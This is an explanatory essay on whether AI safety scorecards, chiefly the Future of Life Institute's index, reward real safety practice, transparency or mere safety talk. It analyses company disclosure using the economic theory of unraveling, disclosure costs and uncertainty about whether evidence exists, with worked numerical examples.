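# Do AI safety indices reward transparency or talk about safety?

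## AI safety indices and the documents they score

An AI safety index is a published scorecard that grades AI companies on a fixed list of safety indicators, such as "publishes a whistleblowing policy". Nonprofits, university groups and at least one private individual produce these scorecards for journalists, regulators, investors, engineers choosing an employer, and others who want to compare AI companies but cannot see inside them.

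The compilers of AI safety indices cannot directly observe the companies' internal work, so they rely mostly on documents. The companies write most of these documents, including safety policies, technical reports on new models, blog posts, and answers to questionnaires. A company can therefore raise its grade by working more safely, by telling the public more about how it works, or by writing better-sounding statements. Anyone who relies on the grade would want to know which of these it reflects. Economists have studied similar questions for decades in markets where sellers know more about the goods than buyers do.

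### How the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. The first edition came out in November 2024, and FLI's home page still listed the July edition in early December 2026.

FLI's staff chose nine companies. They used a public leaderboard of AI models from 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in the most capable systems, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were each represented.

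FLI groups the 37 indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company runs for dangerous capabilities and the access it gives to outside testers. Current Harms (nine) covers models' performance on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) includes publishing the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, signing voluntary codes and taking positions on AI laws.

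The staff collected system cards (technical reports released with new models), research papers, policy documents, interviews, testimony to governments, press investigations and benchmark results. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. They had also emailed each company a survey of about 35 questions on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to the outsiders who test their models. Five companies answered.

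Seven reviewers then graded the evidence. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise, giving every company a letter from A to F against an absolute standard, so in principle all nine companies could have passed or failed. Within a domain, each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI turned the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains for an overall score. Because the domains count equally, the four indicators of Existential Safety together count for as much as the ten of Information Sharing. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

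The table below gives the scores, with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, for comparison.

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | no |
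| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | no |

The highest-scoring company in FLI's index received a C+, and three companies failed. FLI lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another, so the numeric scores are safer to rely on than the letter grades. The top three companies all earned their best grade in Information Sharing, but no company scored above a D+ in Existential Safety.

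The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, although Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Answering could raise a company's score because it is itself one of the indicators and because it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, but companies with more safety work to report may also be more willing to answer. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The missing survey cannot account for the whole drop, because reviewers also faulted xAI for large gaps in its testing and for reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

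FLI is also not neutral. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Those worries might well explain why no company gets a B, but it is less obvious how they would explain the companies' ranking.

A more serious limit for this question is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cannot verify individual companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true. FLI calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. Companies also control what they disclose, and FLI concedes that it has trouble telling a company that does little about safety from one that only publishes little. Its staff therefore chose indicators on which outsiders could see some difference between companies, which leaves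 out some important practices. For example, FLI considers the amount a company spends on protecting its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) critical, but companies rarely disclose it. The reviewers instead look at a different matter, how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

Some of the evidence does not rely on the companies' own statements. Outside groups built the four safety benchmarks that feed into Current Harms, and journalists revealed practices that the companies had not disclosed. Still, Current Harms makes up only one sixth of the overall score, and FLI advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor.

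### Other scorecards and what they read

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

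Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch scores companies using a wider range of public material, including the reports they issue with new models and the safety research they publish. When he relaunched the site in May 2025, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he was not very happy with the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He last updated it in September 2025.

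The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether 13 companies disclose each of 100 things, from the sources of their training data to the energy they use, and found less openness than a year earlier. Seven companies wrote transparency reports for the index, and the team gathered public information on the other six.

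These scorecards are less independent than they look. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had gathered, but its own reviewers did the grading. For safety research, FLI used a list that AI Lab Watch maintains. When FLI and SaferAI agree about a company's framework, it is partly because they read the same passages.

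Indices can also rank companies differently depending on which documents they score. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI team attributes the difference to its choice of document. It says Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion, and that a scorer who also counted research output and model reports would get a different result. SaferAI used all public documents for its first ratings in 2024, but later narrowed the scope, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could tilt the scores towards large companies.

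### Safety practice, transparency and safety talk

A grade might reflect a company's safety practice, its transparency or its safety talk. Safety practice is what the company does to make its systems safe, whether or not outsiders see it. Transparency means publishing facts that let outsiders judge that practice, including facts that count against the company. Safety talk means making statements about safety that would read the same whether the practice was good or bad.

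One answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey shows the difference between practice and transparency. Asked how outside testing relates to its own staff's use of new models, OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Employees across the company were therefore using a model before outsiders had finished testing it for danger. Most safety specialists would call that practice a weakness, and the institute recommends that OpenAI test before broad internal use. The answer was still transparent, since OpenAI disclosed a fact that reflects poorly on it. No other company in the index disclosed how its outside testing and internal use fit together, so some may have better practices than OpenAI and others worse.

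Signatures on voluntary commitments are a fair example of safety talk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Mistral signed but had published none by July 2026. Outsiders can check whether a company later published a framework, but they could not tell from its signature alone whether it intended to. FLI's reviewers nonetheless gave companies without a framework slightly higher Safety Frameworks grades for having signed such commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

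A document's category can change depending on what the company does next. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues cite this case to explain a weakness in their method. They take frameworks at face value, so they may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them, and underrate one that works carefully but writes little down. They add that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits.

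### Sender, reader and type

Economists analyse this sort of problem with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The simplest disclosure model has two players. The sender is the company, which chooses what to publish. The reader is whoever judges the company from what it publishes, such as an index reviewer, a regulator or a customer. The sender's type is the fact that the sender knows and the reader doesn't. Here it is the company's true level of safety, which we can picture as a number from 0 to 100. The company wants the reader to believe that the number is high, and the reader wants to guess it correctly.

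A sensible reader asks which types of company would have written a statement instead of simply accepting it. The company anticipates this reasoning, and the reader expects the company to do so. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company gains by changing what it says and readers' beliefs fit what companies do.

Suppose half of all companies have a safety level of 80 and half a level of 20, and readers take the sentence "safety is our first priority" as proof of an 80. A company at 20 then gains 60 points of reputation by writing the sentence, so soon every company writes it. The average level among companies that write it is now (80 + 20) / 2 = 50, and readers who still guess 80 are wrong about half of them. This is not an equilibrium, because readers have reason to change their guess. In equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change, readers guess 50 whether or not the sentence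 appears. That guess is right on average, and no company gains anything by adding or deleting the sentence. The outcome is not a good one, especially for the companies at 80, which have no way to stand out.

The sentence in this example is cheap talk: a message that takes no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. Verifiable evidence is a disclosure that a company can withhold but cannot fake, because outsiders can check it. If an outside laboratory issues a signed report only to companies whose level is 80, a company at 80 can withhold its report, but a company at 20 has none to show. A reader who sees a report can safely guess 80. It is harder to say what she should think of a company that shows her nothing, and much of the theory of disclosure is about that question.

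Much of what an index reviewer reads falls between these poles. When a company reports in a system card that its model failed to help test subjects plan a biological attack, the claim is specific, and someone with access to the model, the subjects and the questions could in principle repeat the experiment. The reviewer has none of these and takes the result on trust. Whether a claim is verifiable therefore depends on the reader's access as well as the claim's wording.

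Open-weight models are easier to verify because anyone can download and test them without permission. Mistral, which ranked last, complained to Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies like itself. It argued that its models are open to independent scrutiny, while a handful of rivals decide behind closed doors what is safe. This argument has some merit for how a model behaves, but the weights don't show whether Mistral protects whistleblowers or what it would do if it discovered a dangerous capability. Most of FLI's indicators concern matters like these.

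An index that relies on company documents could produce any of three outcomes, and the outcome may vary by indicator. Under full revelation, companies publish what they know, good and bad, readers correctly infer how careful each company is, and the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral measures a real difference in safety practice. Under selective disclosure, companies publish favourable facts and withhold unfavourable ones. A high grade could then go to a careful company or to a careless one that published a few good results and withheld many bad ones, even if everything published is true. Finally, companies could make uninformative claims, which careful and careless companies write alike, and the gap would then measure how much the two companies have written and how well they wrote it.

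## The argument that voluntary disclosure reveals everything

Economists have a proof for full revelation, the most optimistic of these outcomes. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed that a seller who can prove the quality of his product will end up revealing it, even if the quality is poor and no law requires it. Economists had worried instead that if buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, everything sells at the same price and sellers of bad products have every reason to keep quiet. Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning is known as unraveling because sellers stop keeping quiet one quality level at a time.

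### An example with four safety levels

Suppose an AI company's safety level is 25, 50, 75 or 100, and readers consider each equally likely. The company has verifiable evidence of its level, which it can publish or withhold, and it wants readers' guess to be as high as possible.

Readers who infer nothing from a company's silence will guess that it scores the average, (25 + 50 + 75 + 100) / 4 = 62.5. A company at 75 can raise that guess by 12.5 points by publishing, and a company at 100 can raise it by 37.5, so both publish. Companies at 25 and 50 are better off staying silent, because publishing would lower the guess.

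Readers can work out that a silent company must now be at 25 or 50, so they lower their guess to 37.5. A company at 50 would then lose 12.5 points by staying silent, so it publishes too. Only companies at 25 remain, so readers guess 25 when they see no proof. A company at 25 gets the same guess whether or not it publishes. Readers now know the level of every company, including any that published nothing.

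These steps don't need to take time, because companies and readers can work through them in advance. No other outcome is stable, because in any group of silent companies with different levels, the best one is above the group's average and gains by publishing. And if only companies at 50 stayed silent, companies at 25 would stay silent too, to get the same higher rating.

*Module 4*, Jiang's lecture notes from Duke University, gets the same result for a firm whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The market first values a silent firm at 1/2. Firms worth more than that disclose, so the market's valuation of silent firms falls to 1/4, then 1/8, and so on towards zero. If every firm below some cutoff *v* stays silent, a firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Its value *v* must therefore equal the average value of the firms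 below it, *v*/2, which is possible only if *v* is zero.

Milgrom proved his version of the result with an argument about averages. Readers never guess below a company's true level, because the company could always publish its proof instead. In equilibrium, readers are also right on average, so their guesses must average 62.5, as the true levels do. If readers overrated one company, they would have to underrate another, which cannot happen. Every guess must therefore match the true level.

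### Vague but true statements

Companies can usually publish something true but vague instead of choosing between full proof and silence, and Grossman dealt with this case too. He imagined a seller of boxes of apples who is not allowed to lie about the contents. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller promises on the label that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty.

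In Grossman's model, buyers always assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has told them. If an AI company truthfully reports testing for "at least two" of the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework, a reader who reasons the same way should assume it tested for only two.

Grossman's argument does not depend on competition. He thought the result fairly obvious in a market that anyone can enter, where good sellers would want to stand out from bad ones, so he concentrated on a monopolist selling a new product to customers who have never bought from it before and never will again. In that case, the pressure to disclose comes entirely from the buyers' suspicion. They don't need to know what past silences hid, because they can work out which sellers would gain from silence. This makes the argument attractive to apply to AI companies, most of which have a short record.

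Milgrom described a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport any, and his commission grows with the amount the buyer purchases. The two could get stuck, because if the buyer ignores everything she hears, the salesman has no reason to tell her anything useful, and if he tells her nothing useful, she loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom considered this unnatural, since a buyer who received precise evidence would surely use it. Once he required the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, including one she did not expect, full disclosure was the only outcome left.

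### What the argument assumes

The result needs five premises:

- Outsiders can check the evidence. Grossman's buyers can count the apples, but they could not check a promise that a product will make them happy.
- Readers know that the company has the evidence. Milgrom went further and assumed that the buyer can verify the statement that the salesman has reported everything he knows.
- Publishing the evidence costs nothing.
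- Every company wants readers to think it safer, and readers agree on what safer means.
- Readers treat silence as bad news.

*Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, proves the result for any finite list of quality levels. Georgiadis warns that it relies heavily on strong assumptions, including that disclosure is free and that sellers always know their own quality. If disclosure is expensive, or if readers cannot tell whether a company is hiding a test result or never ran the test, a fairly good company may have a legitimate reason to stay silent.

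Milgrom also considered readers with limited attention. Suppose a company has ten test results and a reviewer has time for three. In Milgrom's model, the company shows her its three best results. She knows this, so she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but she cannot tell whether they are mediocre or terrible. A fixed list of indicators helps because the index's staff choose which items she sees. The company still chooses wherever an indicator lets it pick its own examples.

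### Readers who are not suspicious enough

The four-level example shows how much full disclosure depends on readers' distrust of silence. Suppose four-fifths of readers don't find silence suspicious and value any silent company at the average, 62.5. The remaining fifth reason as Grossman's buyers do. If companies at 25 and 50 both stay silent, the suspicious readers value silence at 37.5, and the company at 50 gets an average rating of 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 57.5. Publishing would give it only 50, so it stays silent. It would stay silent even if the suspicious readers assumed the worst and valued silence at 25, since its average rating would still be 55.

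Companies at 75 and 100 still publish, because staying silent would lower their ratings too much. Unraveling therefore stops halfway, and readers on average give the silent companies 57.5 when their true average is 37.5. The companies at 25 benefit most, gaining 32.5 points, while those at 50 gain 7.5.

Unraveling can still happen when some readers are trusting. In this example, a company at 50 publishes if fewer than half of readers are trusting and stays silent if more than two-thirds are. If the share is in between, its best choice depends on what the suspicious readers expect it to do. But the least safe companies benefit from any trusting reader. If two-fifths of readers are trusting, every company above 25 publishes, and a company at 25 that stays silent gets an average rating of 40.

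Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this argument in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then took an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both sides about their beliefs. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Senders therefore seem to have withheld bad news because they correctly expected to benefit from doing so.

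Receivers' actions also matched their stated beliefs, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. Without repeated feedback, many of them assumed that the information senders withheld was better than it was. Reviewers for AI safety indices also get little feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company withheld unless a journalist or a former employee reveals it. Specialists in AI governance may well be more sceptical than participants in a laboratory game, but they have few opportunities to find out whether they are sceptical enough.

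### Restaurants that hide good grades

Field studies complicate this argument because some of the parties that stayed silent had good news. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, where hygiene inspections are unannounced. From October 2011, the inspector began each routine visit by asking the manager whether the county could post a letter grade online. If the manager declined, the website showed "not participating" instead of an A, B, C or D.

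The setting is close to the one in the theory. A public inspector checked the restaurants, they paid nothing, and anyone could see which ones had refused to disclose a grade. Yet only 58% of about 65,000 inspections led to a posted grade. The county published detailed findings from every inspection, which made it possible to work out the grades that the other restaurants would have received. Restaurants with an A disclosed 66% of the time, those with a B 49% and those with a C or D 30%.

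Not posting a grade was therefore only a weak sign of poor hygiene. The restaurant would have received an A in 49% of the inspections without a posted grade, compared with about 70% of those with one (inferred from the figures). A diner who followed Grossman and assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade was among the dirtiest would have been wrong about half of them.

Some of the nondisclosure has ordinary explanations. Managers had to decide before the inspection, so they could not be sure of the grade, although 73% of restaurants with an A on one visit got an A on the next. The owner may also have been away, or an employee may have preferred not to decide. But these reasons don't easily explain another of the study's findings, that the cleanest restaurants were less likely to disclose than slightly worse ones. At each restaurant's latest inspection, about 60% of those with the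 strongest As disclosed, compared with 67% of those with weaker As.

Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, which means staying silent about a strength to show confidence that other evidence will reveal it. In an example they borrow, a very able job candidate expects an excellent recommendation letter, so she can leave her good university grades off her application. A middling candidate can't be sure of such a letter, so he has to list his grades to separate himself from weak candidates. An employer who knows this will not treat missing grades as bad news if the letter is excellent. Yelp reviews play the role of the letter for restaurants, and restaurants with better Yelp records were less likely to disclose an A.

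### Business schools that choose their rankings

Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, found a similar pattern among 240 American business schools. In spring 2012 they checked the main pages of each school's website for any mention of a published ranking. About 65% of schools mentioned at least one, and the top schools were the least likely to do so. Schools that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely than its top ten to mention a ranking from one of five major publications, and the rate fell again further down the list. Schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* also mentioned rankings less, which fits the idea that famous schools rely on what applicants already know.

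Schools were also selective about what they displayed. *The Princeton Review* lists good business schools without ranking them. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on that list, but 30% of the schools not ranked by *U.S. News* did. Of the schools that mentioned any ranking, 72% left out useful details. Some called themselves "top ranked" without naming a publication, some displayed an old ranking without the current one, and some wrote "top 20" when they were exactly 20th.

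A reader who reasons like Grossman's apple buyers would take "top 20" to mean 20th, so the vague wording would not mislead them. Luca and Smith studied websites and did not test how applicants read them, but so many schools would probably not blur their rankings if they expected every applicant to assume the worst.

Their study also found that the five publications that ranked schools in order placed 15 different schools in their top tens, so a school could often find a ranking in which it did well. AI companies can also choose among scorecards, though there are far fewer of them. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, so each company could truthfully cite the scorecard on which it leads the other.

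It is hard to tell whether AI companies countersignal, because the Future of Life Institute counts disclosure towards its overall scores. The companies with the highest overall scores also earn its highest grades for sharing information, which looks like the reverse of the business-school pattern, but a company that kept quiet about excellent work would not rank near the top. A researcher would need a measure of safety that does not depend on disclosure, like the county's inspection records for restaurants.

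### Readers who disagree about what is good

Every diner prefers a cleaner kitchen, but readers of AI companies' documents may want different things. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) showed that this can keep companies silent even when all readers are rational and suspicious. This requires a company to be both unsure what its audience wants and risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average.

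Suppose that only the company knows what share of its safety budget it spends on preventing catastrophes from future AI systems. It spends the rest on present-day harms, such as breaches of privacy. The share is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100%. Half of the company's possible readers care only about catastrophes and give the company a score equal to that percentage. The other half care only about present harms and give it a score of 100 minus that percentage. The company does not know which kind of reader it will face.

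| Share spent on catastrophes | Rating if it discloses | Rating if the companies at 0 and 100% stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 or 100, depending on the reader | 50 from either reader |
| 50% | 50 from either reader | 50 from either reader |
| 100% | 100 or 0, depending on the reader | 50 from either reader |

A company at either extreme takes a risk if it discloses. If it stays silent, readers correctly conclude that it is at one of the extremes but cannot tell which, so both kinds of reader rate it at 50. The average reward is the same either way, but silence removes the risk, so a risk-averse company stays silent. A company at 50% gets the same rating from every reader, so it can disclose without risk. The silent companies are not the worst ones here, because readers disagree about which companies are worst.

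Uncertainty about readers does not by itself stop unraveling. Bond and Zeng explain in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, that a company indifferent to risk would still compare average rewards. Companies with the highest average would disclose, and unraveling would proceed as before. Companies disclose less when they are more risk-averse, but more when their audience is, because an audience that dislikes uncertainty rewards a silent company less.

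Bond and Zeng cite the restaurants and business schools as support for their prediction that extreme types stay silent. I would not rely on that comparison, since few diners want a lower hygiene grade and few applicants want a lower-ranked school. Countersignaling explains those cases better. Bond and Zeng's argument suits companies' environmental and social reports, one of the applications they name, because investors and campaigners may want opposite things from the same company. It also suits some of FLI's indicators. FLI's reviewers criticised companies for working with armed forces, but a defence ministry choosing a supplier might count that work in a company's favour. A company that deals with both audiences has reason to say little about it.

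An index can reduce this problem by publishing its indicators, so that companies know what at least one audience wants. Some of the problem will remain, because the documents the index scores also reach investors, customers and governments.

### How index reviewers read silence

FLI's reviewers faced this question in the Governance and Accountability domain of the July 2026 index, which covers the treatment of whistleblowers. Some found little to evaluate at companies that publish almost nothing, while others noted that nobody had reported any incidents there. Both remarks are accurate, but they suggest different grades. A reviewer who considers only the lack of evidence could give a poor grade, as Grossman would advise, or decline to draw a conclusion. A reviewer who emphasises the lack of reported incidents treats silence as mildly good news.

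Economists can defend the kinder reading of silence in some circumstances. *No news is good news* (2016), an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, analyses companies that risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. That risk pushes companies with bad news to disclose it early, so investors treat silence as a good sign and companies with good news have less reason to announce it. This reading depends on a credible threat that outsiders will find and punish concealment.

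That condition is doubtful for whistleblowing. Reports of retaliation usually reach the public through employees who have somewhere to take a complaint and some protection when they do. If a company has no such channel, a lack of reported incidents could mean that it treats its staff well or that they are afraid to speak. FLI's recommendations lean towards the second explanation. FLI faults the Chinese company Z.ai for having no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents".

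The governance grades show the same pattern. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F. Meta received a D+, although FLI reports that it enforced a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that bars a former employee from criticising the company) and suppressed dissent in other ways. FLI considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, so Meta got a higher grade with a mixed record than other companies did with very little record. The F grades also imply that most reviewers didn't treat silence as a sign of ordinary practice. FLI averages the reviewers' grades, so if more than half had given a C for ordinary practice, the average would have been at least a D.

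Even so, FLI's reviewers did not grade all missing information the same way. Z.ai answered FLI's survey, which includes 16 questions on whistleblowing, and got an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud did not answer and got a D-. Other evidence may justify the difference, but a company comparing the two grades would see little reason to answer next time. Of the four companies with no published safety framework, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- in the Safety Frameworks domain, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. FLI explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, so reviewers seem to have used what they knew about the law to make up for some of the missing information.

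Averaging the reviewers' grades also recreates the earlier problem of mixed readers. Suppose three reviewers grade a silent company on the 25-to-100 scale. Two give it the average of 62.5, and the third assumes the worst and gives it 25, so its score is 50. A company whose true level is 50 would gain nothing by disclosing, and one below 50 would lose. FLI could prevent this by telling reviewers to give every missing item the lowest grade. That rule would encourage disclosure, but it would also punish companies that are silent for innocent reasons, as it would have punished many of Maricopa's A restaurants.

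### What would follow for AI companies

If all five premises held for AI companies, every company above the lowest level would publish its evidence, and readers would correctly infer that any silent company was at that level. Four of the nine companies did not answer FLI's survey. In Grossman's model, that could happen only if all four were tied at the lowest level on everything the survey asks about, so at least one premise probably fails for the survey.

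Only better safety practice would raise a company's grade in such a world. Readers would ignore safety talk and look at the evidence, and transparency would add nothing because they would know every company's true level anyway. Grossman took quality as fixed, but his result implies that if a company raised its true level from 50 to 75, the readers' guess would rise by the full 25 points.

Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require sellers to disclose particular facts. Under his premises, governments only need to enforce a ban on lying. A disclosure requirement would add nothing, because companies would already have published whatever the law could demand. People who want the law to require AI companies to report their safety tests therefore need to believe that at least one of these premises doesn't hold.

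Even if unraveling led companies to disclose everything, readers would learn only what the companies know. A company that has never tested whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon has no result to reveal.

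## Why companies disclose selectively

AI companies reveal much less than the unraveling argument predicts, and two of its premises are especially doubtful for them. Publishing evidence is rarely free, and readers often can't tell whether a company has any evidence to publish. Economists have dropped each premise separately while keeping the rest of the argument. In both versions, companies publish their better results and withhold their worse ones, even though they cannot fake evidence and readers distrust silence.

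### When publishing costs something

In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) explains his 1983 model, in which a firm pays a fixed cost whenever it discloses information. In his view, the most convincing example of such a cost is the loss from giving competitors useful information.

Suppose an AI company's safety level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing proof of it is as bad for the company as a drop of *c* in readers' rating. If *c* is 0.1, a company at 0.7 that publishes is as well off as if it had published nothing and readers had rated it 0.6.

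The least safe companies gain least from publishing, so every company below some cutoff *v* stays silent. Readers work this out and rate silent companies at their average, *v*/2. A company at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing, which leaves it with *v* − *c*, and by staying silent, which gives it *v*/2, so *v* = 2*c*.

At a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies therefore stay silent, and readers rate each of them 0.1. A company at 0.15 could prove that it deserves a higher rating, but it would end up with 0.05 after the cost is subtracted. A company at 0.25 would end up with 0.15, so it publishes. Unraveling begins as it does when disclosure is free, but stops when publishing would raise the best silent company's rating by no more than the cost. Half of companies stay silent at a cost of 0.25, and none publish at 0.5 or more.

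Companies as a group lose from publishing. Readers are right on average, so the average rating is 0.5 however much companies reveal. When 0.1 is deducted for publishing, four-fifths of companies still publish, which leaves the average company with 0.42. Before learning their own safety levels, they would all prefer an agreement to publish nothing. Verrecchia points out more generally that firms often do better by committing to a disclosure policy in advance than by deciding case by case. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, since a company with a safety level of 0.9 could break it and end up with 0.8 instead of 0.5.

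Companies' own explanations give some idea of what *c* includes. Google told Wan and colleagues, who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, that describing its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. It also said that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic's explanation for 27 of the index's 100 items was that the information was proprietary. Disclosure also carries legal risks. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have reason not to describe their training data, and a company that reports a model's risks may make it easier for injured customers to sue. Disclosure also takes staff time, and one company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

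Outsiders cannot easily check these costs, and a company with something to hide could cite security as readily as one with real secrets. Security still seems to leave room for some disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which had cited security or trade secrets on other items. Wan and colleagues think companies can give the level of detail they ask for with little or no loss of security.

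Competitive harm doesn't always lead to silence either. Verrecchia models a market with two producers, only one of which knows how strong demand will be. If that firm reveals that demand is strong, its competitor produces more and takes some of its revenue. The firm reveals everything anyway, because it wants investors to value it highly today and they would take silence as a sign of weak demand. It would have done better to commit to silence before learning how strong demand would be. Verrecchia warns that results of this kind depend heavily on a model's assumptions, so the formula *v* = 2*c* is better used to illustrate how costs stop unraveling than to predict how many AI companies will stay silent.

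A company may also publish information later that it would withhold at a model's release, because a trade secret about the model is worth less once a competitor's model has overtaken it. An index that collects evidence on a fixed date would treat a company that planned to publish a month later as not having disclosed.

### When readers cannot tell whether the evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not help a competitor, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the mathematics of this argument.

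Suppose again that safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that publishing is free. A company has verifiable evidence of its level with probability *p*. Otherwise it has nothing to publish, perhaps because it never ran the test. Companies that have evidence publish it if their level is above some cutoff *t*.

Readers who see no evidence could be looking at either sort of company. A share 1 − *p* of all companies have no evidence, and their average level is 1/2. A share *pt* have evidence and are hiding it, and their average level is *t*/2. The average level of all silent companies is therefore

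[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A company at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing, which gives it a rating of *t*, and silence, which gives it this average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution is *t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*))/*p*. The table shows what this means for several values of *p*.

| Probability that a company has evidence | Cutoff | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
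|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | none |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Suppose 1,000 companies have safety levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 80% of them have evidence of their level. The 200 without evidence have an average level of 0.5. Of the 800 with evidence, about 247 are below 0.31 and stay silent, and their average is about 0.15. The 447 silent companies together average 0.31. If readers can't tell the silent companies apart and assume each is average, a company with evidence that its level is 0.25 is better off saying nothing.

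When fewer companies have evidence, those that do are more likely to hide it, because a larger share of silent companies have none to disclose. Readers' ratings are right on average but wrong about nearly every silent company. For example, a careful company with a true safety level of 0.9 that never ran the test is rated 0.31, the same as a company that ran it and learned that its level was 0.

At an AI company, *p* is mostly the chance that somebody ran a particular test and kept the result. None of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the questions used to test its model. Overlap matters because the model may have memorised the answers. Some companies may have measured it and disliked the result, while others may never have measured it. But a company certainly knows who supplies its computing power, so if it doesn't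 disclose that, it must have a reason other than not knowing.

Index compilers can reduce the number of companies with an innocent reason for silence by asking whether a test took place as well as what it found. Wan and colleagues adopted a similar rule in 2025. If another firm holds the information, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used, they give the point to a company that says so and names the firm. This makes silence on such an item harder to excuse. The rule works less well for tests a company could have run itself, because a company can show a result but can hardly prove that it has none.

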